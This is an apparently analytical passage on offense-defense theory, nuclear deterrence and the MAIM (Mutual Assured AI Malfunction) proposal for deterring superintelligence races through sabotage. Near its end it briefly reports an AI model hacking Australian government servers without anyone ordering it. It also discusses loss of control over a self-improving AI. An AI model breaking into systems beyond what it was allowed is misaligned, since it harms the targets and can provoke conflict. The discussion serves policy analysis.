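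A demonstration is persuasive largely because it shows that an attack has become cheap. If breaking DES had still cost $20 million, the Electronic Frontier Foundation could not have built its machine, and the officials who called such attacks impractical would have been closer to right. The case for harmless demonstrations therefore supports giving defenders the cheap tools first more than it supports keeping attacks expensive. It is strongest where somebody can set a deadline for acting on the warning. Google can do that for every website that wants visitors from Chrome, but nobody has that power over a clinic with an old scanner.

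## Can an advantage for attackers make war rarer or less costly?

Most scholars of international relations think war becomes more likely when attack is easy, partly because a government that buys more weapons after a scare may frighten its neighbors into doing the same. James Fearon doubts this, because rulers who could lose everything in a war have a good reason not to start one. In a later model that builds on his work, wars are short if attackers have a large enough advantage, and states may end up better off than in an expensive peace.

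Cheap attack does not always favor attackers, so these arguments matter only for the cases in which it does.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, even among states that want nothing from each other. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its sea lanes open, but the same navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary objected that it would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could threaten Berlin. The Germans knew that Britain could already seize their colonies and shipping whenever the two countries quarreled.

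Jervis contrasts this with safety inside a country, where bars on a window worry only burglars. Patching software is like barring a window, but a government's stockpile of zero-day exploits is more like the navy, because other governments can't tell whether it is meant to deter or attack them.

The offense-defense balance partly determines how bad the dilemma gets. Suppose a state needs 50 cents' worth of new forces to offset each dollar its rival adds. If one side adds $100, the other restores its safety with $50, the first replies with $25, and total spending levels off at $200. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the replies are $150, then $225, and they keep growing.

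The balance also affects how states behave in a crisis. If whoever strikes first will probably win, waiting is dangerous even for a government that would prefer peace, and each side knows that the other thinks the same way. Jervis adds that wars tend to be quick and decisive when attackers have the advantage. He considers this a further danger because the winner profits, which makes war more tempting.

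### How easy conquest leads to war

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) developed these ideas into a list of ten effects of offense dominance. He calls offense dominant whenever conquest is easier than usual, even if defending is still easier than attacking. Some of the effects are straightforward. Aggressive states see opportunities for easy gains. Peaceful states want wider borders because they can't defend their current ones. They also fiercely resist a rival's small gains because the rival can use them to make larger ones.

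An advantage for attackers can also give states a reason to strike early. Suppose a surprise strike turns a 2-to-1 disadvantage in forces into a 2-to-1 advantage. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, neither side can conquer the other before or after the strike, so there is little point in launching it. If an attacker needs only one and a half times as many, the strike decides which country survives. When such a small advantage is enough for conquest, a state that expects to be weaker in five years also has a reason to fight now.

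An advantage for attackers also harms diplomacy. Governments keep more secrets, break agreements sooner and try to make changes before others can respond, and those changes are hard to reverse without a fight. Governments also build larger armies and choose more offensive plans, which make conquest even easier.

To test the theory, Van Evera rated the balance between attack and defense in Europe for each period since 1789 and compared it with the amount of war among the great powers. War was rare from 1816 to 1856, from 1871 to 1890 and after 1945, when leaders mostly thought conquest was hard. It was common from 1792 to 1815 and from 1890 to 1945. The amount of war matched leaders' beliefs about the balance more closely than the actual balance, because before 1914 they badly overrated attack.

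However, these ratings are Van Evera's own judgments, and they cover diplomacy as well as weapons. He counts alliances against aggressors, and Britain's readiness to oppose whoever was winning on the continent, as part of the defense. Fearon objects that this comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to prevent it. He prefers to treat such diplomacy as a possible response to military danger. If easy conquest frightens states into forming alliances that keep the peace, someone using Van Evera's method could attribute that peace to defense.

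Van Evera accepts that offensive forces sometimes preserve peace. In 1938 and 1939, for example, France needed some ability to attack Germany in order to protect Czechoslovakia and Poland. Such forces can deter an aggressor without provoking it if the aggressor knows that its own conduct caused the hostility, that the other side has no deeper wish for conquest, and that it cannot destroy those forces by striking first. Van Evera considers these conditions rare. They also require that only the peaceful side has the offensive advantage, so they give little reason to expect that tools anyone can download would preserve peace.

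When conquest is easy, he says, states that are content with what they have help each other sooner, because a neighbor's defeat could lead directly to their own. This limits the danger, but he thinks the other effects outweigh it.

### When a ruler can lose everything

Fearon agrees that some of these dangers are plausible, but he thinks the list leaves out an effect that discourages war. A stronger offense makes a war more likely to end in total victory or total defeat, and less likely to end in a stalemate or a small change in the border. A ruler who wants to stay in power should dislike this wider range of outcomes.

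His example uses a state that controls a share x of its region and values that share at √x, so losing a province hurts it more than gaining one of the same size would help. Under one technology, war ends in total defeat or total victory with equal chances. The expected value is (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5, the same as holding a quarter of the region for certain. Under the other, war ends in total defeat, total victory or a draw that leaves the state with half the region, each with a one in three chance. The expected value is (0 + 0.71 + 1)/3, or about 0.57, the same as holding about 32% of the region for certain.

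A peaceful division of the region can last only if both states prefer it to attacking. If wars are always decisive, any division that gives each state at least 25% meets this condition. If draws are possible, each state needs at least 32%, so fewer divisions are acceptable. Fearon expects bargaining to fail more often when fewer deals are acceptable to both sides, which would make war more likely if draws are possible.

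This argument is about variance, which is separate from the offense-defense balance. An innovation could make wars more decisive without helping attackers more than defenders, though better roads and supply systems probably made wars more decisive and favored attackers too. They also raised the reward for striking first and may have reduced each side's losses by shortening wars. Both effects leave fewer acceptable deals, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether war becomes rarer.

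### Two centuries of European wars

Because a period's offense-defense balance is hard to judge from its weapons, Fearon infers it from how its wars went. He takes long wars with many sieges and few decisive battles as a sign that defense had the advantage, and short wars in which much territory changed hands as a sign that offense did.

By this measure, defense was strong from 1648 to 1789. Engineers had learned to build fortresses that could withstand cannon, and a general who bypassed one left his supply line exposed. Commanders couldn't let armies full of unwilling recruits forage, because the men would desert. Frederick the Great complained that the most a prince could hope for was a small frontier town, or land that would not pay the interest on the campaign's cost. Then revolutionary France raised a mass army of motivated soldiers who could live off the land, and Napoleon showed that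 such an army could reach an enemy's capital.

Fearon compares the wars before and after this change, using a data set compiled by the political scientist Jack Levy:

| Wars involving a great power | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Wars per year with great powers on both sides | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths per war | 152,000 | 39,000 |

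The great powers fought each other less than a third as often in the period when offense was stronger. Their battle deaths also fell, from about 34,000 a year to about 7,000, calculated by multiplying the number of wars by the average deaths per war and dividing by the number of years in each period.

Rulers had also begun to run greater personal risks. From 1648 until the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne because of a war. Fearon cites a study of the years 1815 to 1975 in which 18.8% of governments that fought a war fell violently during it or within three years of its end, about twice the rate for states at peace. The figure was 44% for governments that started a war and lost it. States also seem to have become more selective about the wars they started. Great powers won slightly more than half of the wars they started before 1800, but almost three-quarters of those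 they started in the nineteenth century.

The variance argument also helps explain why Britain, safe behind the English Channel, fought so often. Its colonial wars put nobody in London at risk. Germany, which had the most exposed borders of the major powers, took part in fewer than half as many wars after 1815 as Britain, France or Russia.

These figures are a problem for the standard view, but they only weakly support the claim that offense causes peace. They compare only two periods, which differ in many other ways. The treaties of 1815 settled quarrels that had caused repeated wars, and monarchs now had to justify a war to their own people. Fearon himself thinks this need for justification worked alongside the military change. Great powers had also been fighting each other less and less since about 1500. And if governments mostly start wars they expect to win quickly, the wars we observe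 will be short even in a period when most attacks would have failed.

Fearon also reports two facts that favor the standard view. The great powers have not fought each other since they acquired nuclear weapons, which most scholars think favor defense. And 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815 were between neighbors or countries separated by less than 150 miles of water, as we would expect if distance protects a defender.

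The choice of periods matters even more for judging whether the world became safer. Fearon leaves out 1792 to 1815 because those wars revealed the new power of the offense, which is reasonable for his purpose. But they were also the transition to the new period, so a judgment about safety has to include their deaths. By Levy's count, they killed about 2.5 million soldiers of the great powers, roughly 1.7 million more than the old rate would have produced in those years. In the quieter century that followed, about 2.7 million fewer died than at the old rate. On these figures, the change had prevented only about 1 million deaths on net by 1913, and the First World War then killed more soldiers than all of these wars together.

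Fearon notes that, over the long run, wars between the great powers have become less frequent but far bloodier, with the five in the twentieth century averaging 4.3 million battle deaths. A fall in the number of wars is therefore poor evidence that expected harm has fallen.

Van Evera replied that the variance argument was logically sound, but that he had found very few leaders in history who treated easy conquest as a reason for caution. That is a fair challenge, although a ruler who decides against a war may leave no record of why.

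### A model of two armed states

Even if easy conquest makes war more likely, each war might do less damage. Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe built a model to see whether that could leave states better off.

It has two identical states. In each period, a state has resources worth 1 and spends a share a of them on arms, which are useless except for fighting. The states also care about disputed issues worth W, which they split evenly in peace. If neither attacks, each gets 1 − a + W/2 in every period. A war eliminates one of them for good. The loser gets nothing from then on, while the winner takes all of W, gains a value ℓ from ruling the loser's territory, and never has to buy arms again. It also pays a cost c in each period for having fought. With δ as the value of a payoff one period from now relative to the same payoff today, the prize for winning is

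φ = [W − c + δ(1 + ℓ)] / (1 − δ).

A state that attacks wins with probability

m × attacker's arms / (m × attacker's arms + defender's arms).

The number m measures the attacker's advantage. If m is 3, an attacker has an even chance of winning against a force three times its size. If m is 1/3, it needs three times the defender's forces for the same chance. When both sides attack at once, a coin flip decides which of them gets the advantage.

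Peace lasts only if each state has enough arms that its rival would gain nothing by building up and attacking. As m rises, each state needs more arms to deter its rival, so peace becomes more expensive. If m is high enough, no amount of arms is enough, and the states fight.

In a war, each state spends mφ/(m + 1)² on arms, provided it has more than that. Spending is highest when m is 1, because an extra regiment then does the most to improve the odds. When m is much higher, winning depends mainly on who gets the attacker's advantage, and extra forces add little. So once offense has the advantage, increasing it further makes states spend less on fighting.

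To see the size of these effects, let W = 0.6, c = 0.1, ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.5, so the prize φ is 3. "Total welfare" is the present value of both states' payoffs.

| Attacker's advantage, m | Outcome | Share each state spends on arms | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Peace | 2% | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | Peace | 21% | 4.4 |
| 1 | War | 75% | 3.5 |
| 3 | War | 56% | 3.9 |
| 9 | War | 27% | 4.5 |

Welfare follows a U shape, falling and then rising as m increases. Peace breaks down when m reaches about 0.57, by which point each state is spending 37% of its resources on arms. A jump in m from 0.5 to 9 starts a war but still raises total welfare slightly, from 4.4 to 4.5, because the states no longer have to spend resources on maintaining an armed peace.

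The best outcome is still at the top of the table. However large m becomes, total welfare in this example never exceeds 5, while a peace that required no arms would be worth 5.2. Trager and his co-authors say that a strong defensive advantage is best, and that joining two states by agreement would be better than joining them by conquest. But they challenge the idea that every step toward offense makes things worse.

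Napoleon's campaigns fit the idea that attackers raise smaller armies when conquest is easy. He invaded Prussia in 1806 with the 160,000 men he had nearby and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia was too large and too poor for that kind of war, so in 1812 he spent months assembling an army of 685,000, most of whom died, deserted or were captured. Easy conquest made the war with Prussia smaller, but it also left him free to invade Russia later.

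### What the gain depends on

The payoffs also show when a decisive war beats an armed peace. With a very large m, states spend almost nothing on the war itself, and total welfare is higher than in peace only if

2a > c + δ(1 − ℓ).

The left side is what the two states together spend on arms in peacetime. The right side is the cost of the war, plus the value lost if the conqueror gets less from the territory than its former owner did. In the worked example the right side is only 0.1, so war is preferable to peace once peace requires each state to spend more than 5% on arms.

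The result reverses with less convenient numbers, such as those in the paper's own example, where W, c and ℓ are all 0.5 and δ is 0.9. War would then be an improvement only if each state were spending more than 47.5% on arms, but peace breaks down before the burden passes 27%. The worst peace is worth about 19.6 to the two states together, while the best war is worth only 15.5. The curve still turns upward at the end, but it never returns to its peacetime level. The model therefore proves that a shift toward offense *can* leave states better off, but it gives little reason to expect that it will.

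The result also depends on patience. States that care about the future as much as the present put everything they have into winning, whatever m is, so the saving on arms disappears. To deal with this, the paper adds a second saving. It models a war as a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(m + 1) and otherwise decides the war. The expected number of operations is (m + 1)/m, which is 2 when the sides are balanced and about 1.1 when m is 9. If each operation costs the same, easier conquest makes war cheaper even for patient states.

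Leaders get that saving only if they judge the balance correctly. If a government believes m is 9 when it is 1/9, it expects about one operation but gets ten. Such errors lead governments to start wars as readily as if attackers had the advantage, but the wars are as long and destructive as when defenders have it. The paper lists six invasions that were supposed to be quick but turned into years of attrition, from Japan's attack on Korea in 1592 to Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980. Van Evera finds that European leaders repeatedly overrated the offense.

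### Winners, losers and third parties

Total welfare in the model is the welfare of states. In the war at m = 9, the winner ends up with 3.7 and the loser with 0.7, while in the peace at m = 0.5 each state has 2.2. The average is slightly higher after the war, but the loser has about two-thirds less than it does in the peace. If we value these payoffs by their square roots, as Fearon does in his example, the gamble of war is worth the same to each state as a guaranteed 1.9, so both would prefer the peace.

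The total of 4.5 leaves out the welfare of the people who live in the losing state. It includes 1 for the value that the winner puts on ruling them. Counting that 1 makes sense if they live as well under the new government as under the old one, because the land and the people are still productive. But if the winner simply takes what they produce, the 1 is a transfer from them, and the total without it is 3.5, well below the 4.4 of the armed peace. The war's dead count only so far as they are part of the cost c, which falls on the winner alone. A conqueror could massacre the defeated, as the Mongols did in Baghdad, without changing the result, provided the ruined territory was still worth as much to him.

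The model also has only two states, so there can be no more wars after the first. With more than two, the winner still faces other rivals. After Toyotomi Hideyoshi unified Japan in 1590 with the help of siege cannon, he had perhaps the most powerful army in the world and no rivals left at home. Two years later he sent it to invade Korea, in a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Trager and his co-authors cite Japan's later peace under the Tokugawa family, which lasted more than two centuries, as evidence for their argument, but Japan's unification also led to the war in Korea.

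Whether easier conquest made war in ancient China more or less costly depends on which years are counted. Better siege engines and mass infantry made conquest easier there over several centuries. The number of independent states fell from about two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven in the late fifth century and one in 221 BCE. Van Evera treats this as a case of easy conquest causing war, because fighting became almost constant and victors massacred their prisoners. Trager and his co-authors think easy conquest ended war, because Qin conquered the remaining states in nine years and prosperity eventually followed under the Han dynasty.

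Both accounts are accurate, but one describes the transition and the other the later state. The transition lasted more than two hundred years, and Qin collapsed into civil war about fifteen years after its victory. Nobody who compared the two paths in 400 BCE would have lived to see any benefit, and modestly discounting future harm would have erased the benefit.

### Does the balance change at all?

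All of this assumes that new technology shifts the balance between offense and defense enough to matter. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that it usually doesn't. Weapons have become far more destructive over the past few centuries, yet the share of people who die in conflict hasn't risen to match. He infers that technologies tend to help both attackers and defenders, and that we should be slow to believe the next one will be different.

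This is a useful warning against predicting disaster from a list of what attackers could do with a new tool. Cullen O'Keefe, who works on law and AI, replied that deaths in conflict do not measure the offense-defense balance. The two-state model shows why they may not. When m rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the attacker's advantage grows fivefold and each state's arms spending rises almost ninefold, but the states are at peace in both cases, so no one dies in either. In Fearon's data, deaths fell by about four-fifths as the offense grew stronger.

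Steady deaths could therefore mean that the balance did not change, or that it changed and people adapted by spending more, forming alliances or starting fewer wars. Tabarrok could reply that this adaptation is what matters, and for judging total harm he would have a point. But a count of deaths leaves out what people spent or gave up to adapt. Cheap attack could also still do harm if the balance held steady, as Fearon's example of better battlefield medicine showed.

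### Attacks that conquer nothing

Fearon's argument and the two-state model are both about armies that can take a capital city. Most attacks on software, such as breaking into another country's ministries or shutting down its railways for a day, put the attacking government in little danger of losing power if they fail. In Fearon's terms, they resemble the eighteenth-century wars on the frontier or Britain's colonial campaigns, which rulers could start often because they risked so little. Making such attacks cheaper does not add the danger that would make a ruler cautious.

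Cyberattacks don't end rivalries either. In the two-state model, the gain comes after the war, when the winner no longer has to pay for arms because its only rival is gone. After a cyberattack, the victim restores its systems, patches the flaw and spends more on security the following year. The attacker also spends more, because it now expects retaliation. A world of cheap hacking therefore looks more like the middle rows of the table, where both sides spend heavily, except that its conflicts are also indecisive.

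AI could still make real conquest easier, for instance by letting one state disable another's air defenses before an invasion. If war would cost even the winner more than victory is worth, the model has no war at any value of m. In the worked example, this would require c to exceed 0.8 instead of 0.1. The cost of war prevents it in this case, and the attacker's advantage contributes nothing. Trager and his co-authors suggest that nuclear weapons may have made war this costly for many countries, in which case better cyberweapons or AI-enabled weapons would not make attacking worthwhile.

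## Does retaliation still deter when many can attack cheaply?

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that easy attack can prevent war. Destroying a city with missiles costs far less than reliably protecting it. If a defense stopped 95% of 1,000 incoming warheads, 50 would still get through. Yet the great powers have not fought each other directly on a large scale since the Korean War ended in 1953. The nearest exception is the border fighting between Soviet and Chinese troops in 1969, which both governments kept small.

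If cheap attacks made more governments as careful as nuclear weapons have made some, they might save a great many lives. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the victim of a missile attack would almost certainly know who had launched it. Far more people can launch AI-enabled attacks on software, and those attacks are much harder to trace.

### Punishment and denial

An attacker who weighs costs and benefits goes ahead only if

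s × G > c + a × P.

Here s is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is what success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of the attack. With probability a, the victim identifies the attacker and hits back, doing damage P. Deterrence by denial lowers s, while deterrence by punishment raises a × P.

Suppose an attack costs 4 and has a 50% chance of gaining the attacker 10. Without retaliation, the attacker expects to gain 1. A 10% chance of losing 20 to retaliation is an average loss of 2, which is enough to deter the attack. If AI cuts the cost of the attack to 0.4, the attacker expects to gain 4.6 before retaliation, and the same threat no longer deters it. To restore deterrence, the victim would have to raise the punishment above 46 or the chance of delivering it above 23%. Better defenses would also restore deterrence if they cut the attack's chance of success to below 24%.

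In the past, many attacks never happened because they were too much trouble, and cheap offense removes that protection. It also makes retaliation cheaper, so a small country that could never afford its own military hackers might now be able to hit back. This helps against a neighboring government but does little against an attacker nobody can identify.

### Did nuclear weapons keep the peace?

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious. A government can hope to win a conventional war quickly and lose little, but it knows that if even a few of a nuclear rival's warheads survived its attack, they could do more harm than any conquest is worth. A state therefore doesn't need as many weapons as its enemy, only enough that some would survive an attack. Waltz concluded that people should welcome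 a slow spread of nuclear weapons more than they feared it.

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a 1995 book, replied that the people handling nuclear weapons work in military organizations, which follow routines, hide mistakes and have their own interests. In the early 1950s, some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal, and civilian leaders refused. A new nuclear state with a weak civilian government might be unable to stop its officers from launching such an attack. Its armed forces might also fail to protect their weapons against a first strike.

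Sagan had also studied nuclear accidents. On the night of October 25, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

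There were other near misses. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps toward detonation. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Waltz answered that no accident had led to war, and that small arsenals are simpler to look after than the huge American and Soviet ones.

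The long peace doesn't settle the dispute. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1953, there would still have been a 48% chance of getting through all 73 years without one. Whether nuclear weapons have made the world safer also depends on how many people such a war would kill. The two world wars killed very roughly 90 million people, or about 2 million a year averaged over 1900 to 1945. If a nuclear war would kill 500 million, expected deaths are below 2 million a year only if the yearly chance of war is below 0.4%. Even this comparison favors nuclear weapons, since it assumes that world wars would otherwise have continued at the same rate. The record since 1953 is compatible with a yearly chance above or below 0.4%.

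### What changes when there are many attackers

Waltz defended a slow spread of nuclear weapons from a few states to a few more. If each of n actors independently has a chance p of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Actors | Yearly chance that each attacks | Chance of at least one attack | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.009 |
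| 100 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% | 1 |

Each of the 10,000 actors in the last row is one-tenth as likely to attack as each of the nine, yet together they produce over a hundred times as many attacks. To bring the total down to 0.9%, each actor's yearly chance of attacking would have to fall to about one in a million.

The average also doesn't show who is likely to attack. Suppose 9,990 of the 10,000 would never attack, and the other ten each have a 10% chance of attacking. The average is still 0.01%, and the chance of at least one attack is 65%. A threat of retaliation that deters everyone except those ten would not reduce that risk.

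The danger of many people being able to attack cheaply depends on how much harm one attack can do. Criminals already break into thousands of networks a year, and societies withstand the damage. The prospect becomes frightening if a small group, or even one person, can kill on a scale that only states can today.

### Who did it, and what can they lose?

To retaliate, a country has to know who attacked it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI-assisted attacks to be harder to trace, which would tempt anyone who thinks they can escape blame. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI could imitate another country's coding style and habits. Russian military hackers used the same tactic in 2018, when they disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained forged clues pointing to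 North Korea. Investigators eventually saw through the forgery, but a government under pressure to respond within hours might not.

Sometimes nobody ordered the attack. In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion column, warns that such an incident could start a war that nobody wants. Australia is an American ally, but if the servers had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe the hack was an accident.

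The victim must also still be able to retaliate after the attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a nuclear first strike would have to be worth before a state would risk it:

V = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π.

Here π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can use them, D is the damage if this fails, and I is the cost of the strike. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a strike with a 10% chance of disarming the rival is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 9,100. That threshold falls to 1,020 at a 50% chance and to about 122 at 90%.

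AI could raise π. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that it might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defense work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence, but adds that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Countermeasures also take time. The US Navy began building its newest class of missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish the first in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century (*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, 2025). If AI speeds up weapons research, a weakness could appear long before anyone can redesign the fleet.

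A government that plans to retaliate with a stockpile of software exploits loses each one when somebody fixes the flaw it relies on. So two of the arguments for cheap offense partly conflict. If cheap searching leaves fewer flaws in software, fewer are available for cheap retaliation.

Finally, the attacker needs something to lose. North Korea was already under heavy sanctions when the United States publicly blamed it for the WannaCry ransomware attack in December 2017. It kept hacking, and in 2025 the FBI blamed it for stealing $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange. Criminal gangs often live where the police will not arrest them. Pressure on them still has some effect. Police seized the servers of the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, and the analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments fell by about a third that year. But more victims were also refusing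 to pay, which is closer to deterrence by denial than by punishment.

Punishment probably still restrains governments from the worst attacks on countries that can hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, observe that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, and that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive one. That is weak evidence by itself, since a rival may have had no reason to try. But Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, so this restraint doesn't seem to protect countries less able to retaliate.

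### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* about the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect states to hold back because rivals could sabotage their projects easily and cheaply. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction.

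The paper argues that rivals have reason to fear a state's project to build superintelligence whether it succeeds or fails. If that state alone had superintelligence, it might invent weapons that overwhelmed all its rivals. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. The most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research on the next generation of AI. In the paper's example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work at about 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of work would take a year.

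Rivals also have to find out about the project and be able to disrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues think both are fairly easy, because frontier AI needs enormous data centers and companies guard their secrets poorly. A rival could begin with spying, then have insiders or hackers sabotage the training. If that failed, it could attack the cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles. Burying a data center to protect it would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

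The remaining premise is that states would rather sabotage a rival than live with the risk. If every state knows this, none will start a bid for dominance that rivals are sure to wreck. The standoff would postpone superintelligence and give states a reason to accept inspections. The paper even proposes that they agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972. Because MAIM aims to preserve cheap offense, it is an unusually direct version of the argument that cheap offense can make the world safer.

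Critics have questioned every step of this argument. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, since AI may improve gradually, spies can steal models, and nuclear forces may remain effective. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI research runs by itself. If they are right, rivals would have less time to notice and act.

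### When would a rival strike?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and photographing data centers are poor ways for a state to judge a rival's progress in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed relatively little computing power. Work spread over many laboratories is also hard to track, and the spying required looks much like an attempt to steal the technology.

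If real bids for dominance are rare, most alarms can be false even when spies are good. Suppose a rival makes a bid in 2% of years, spies detect 90% of bids, and they raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Only about 27% of alarms are then real, so a state that acted on every alarm would usually attack a harmless project. Cheap sabotage increases the danger because more states can carry it out. If ten states each had an independent 5% chance per year of misjudging a project, the chance of at least one misjudgment in a given year would be about 40%.

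*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists conditions for deterrence and focuses on the red line, the step that triggers sabotage. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as the red line. MIRI objects that this comes very late and that developers approach it in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues see as arguably an early stage of the feedback loop. Inspections would help, but MIRI considers the proposal circular because a state needs a believable threat to obtain inspections and needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

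Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics have compared MAIM too closely with nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a rival disrupts the project before it succeeds, so the threat does not depend on surviving a first strike. It also does not depend on attribution, because sabotage can ruin a training run even if no one identifies the saboteur. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines, because a vague threat can work if governments keep talking to each other. They add that in most projections, recursive self-improvement takes months or years to reach superintelligence.

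The point about attribution is partly right, but the victim will still want to know whom to blame, and may retaliate against the wrong country. Vagueness seems a larger problem for AI research than for power grids, because a blackout is obvious, while two governments could honestly disagree about whether a laboratory has automated its research.

### Would sabotage stop anything?

MIRI classes the threat to sabotage an AI project as deterrence by denial, which works only if the sabotage is likely to make the project fail. MIRI doubts that it is, since developers can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments, sabotage has slowed both sides' AI projects without stopping them.

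If a project needs 24 months of work and sabotage destroys three months' worth in every six, the project takes about 48 months. To stop it, saboteurs would have to destroy work as fast as developers can do it. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that the United States had nearly 3,000 data centers planned or under construction in late 2025. Few of them could train a frontier model alone, but together they give a determined government many places to continue the work.

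Hendrycks and Khoja say that delay is still useful. Sabotage would show how seriously a rival takes the danger, and protecting against it would use up money meant for research. If the sabotaged state carried on regardless, its rivals would know its intentions. A delay may also keep two countries level, though not if they sabotage each other equally. MIRI fears that states would find delay inadequate and threaten cities or armies instead, which would mean a return from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment and make escalation more likely.

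The war with Iran in 2026 gave the first real evidence about attacks on data centers. In early March, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reported that drones had hit several Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers between them, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). It quotes an insurance executive who calls data centers essentially giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, which owners can do little to harden against bombs. The Amazon sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

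This supports the premise that wrecking a data center is cheap and repairing one is slow. But customers could often use computers elsewhere, so losing a building did not necessarily end a program. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that the Emirates are now considering underground sites, the kind of hardening that states are supposed to avoid under MAIM. Sparing everyday services, as the paper recommends, may also be difficult because Pentagon networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps (Fortune, 2026).

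The Iranian strikes are much weaker evidence of whether a state would dare to attack a nuclear rival in peacetime. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might therefore decide that American dominance is a smaller risk than sabotaging an American project. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over research that looks harmless, but think one might take the risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, though by then it might be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates the danger of escalation, with or without MAIM. They may be right, but that doesn't make the threat more believable.

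People now discuss such attacks openly. In September 2026, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* reported an American expert's proposal for military strikes on Chinese data centers to prevent a breakthrough. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote the same month that American AI seriously endangered Chinese infrastructure. The minister seems to fear hacking more than world domination, though. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but threatening its laboratories might persuade it to start.

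Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that holding back on frontier AI is already the rational choice for both the US and China, in which case each mainly needs a way to check that the other is doing so. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, wants states to declare publicly that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A state that had won the AI race might be too strong to punish, but Manheim hopes that a future superintelligence would treat the declaration as guidance.

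MAIM gives good reasons to expect states to spy on each other's AI projects and sometimes damage them, but weaker reasons to expect any state to stop its own project.

### Drones that make invasion harder

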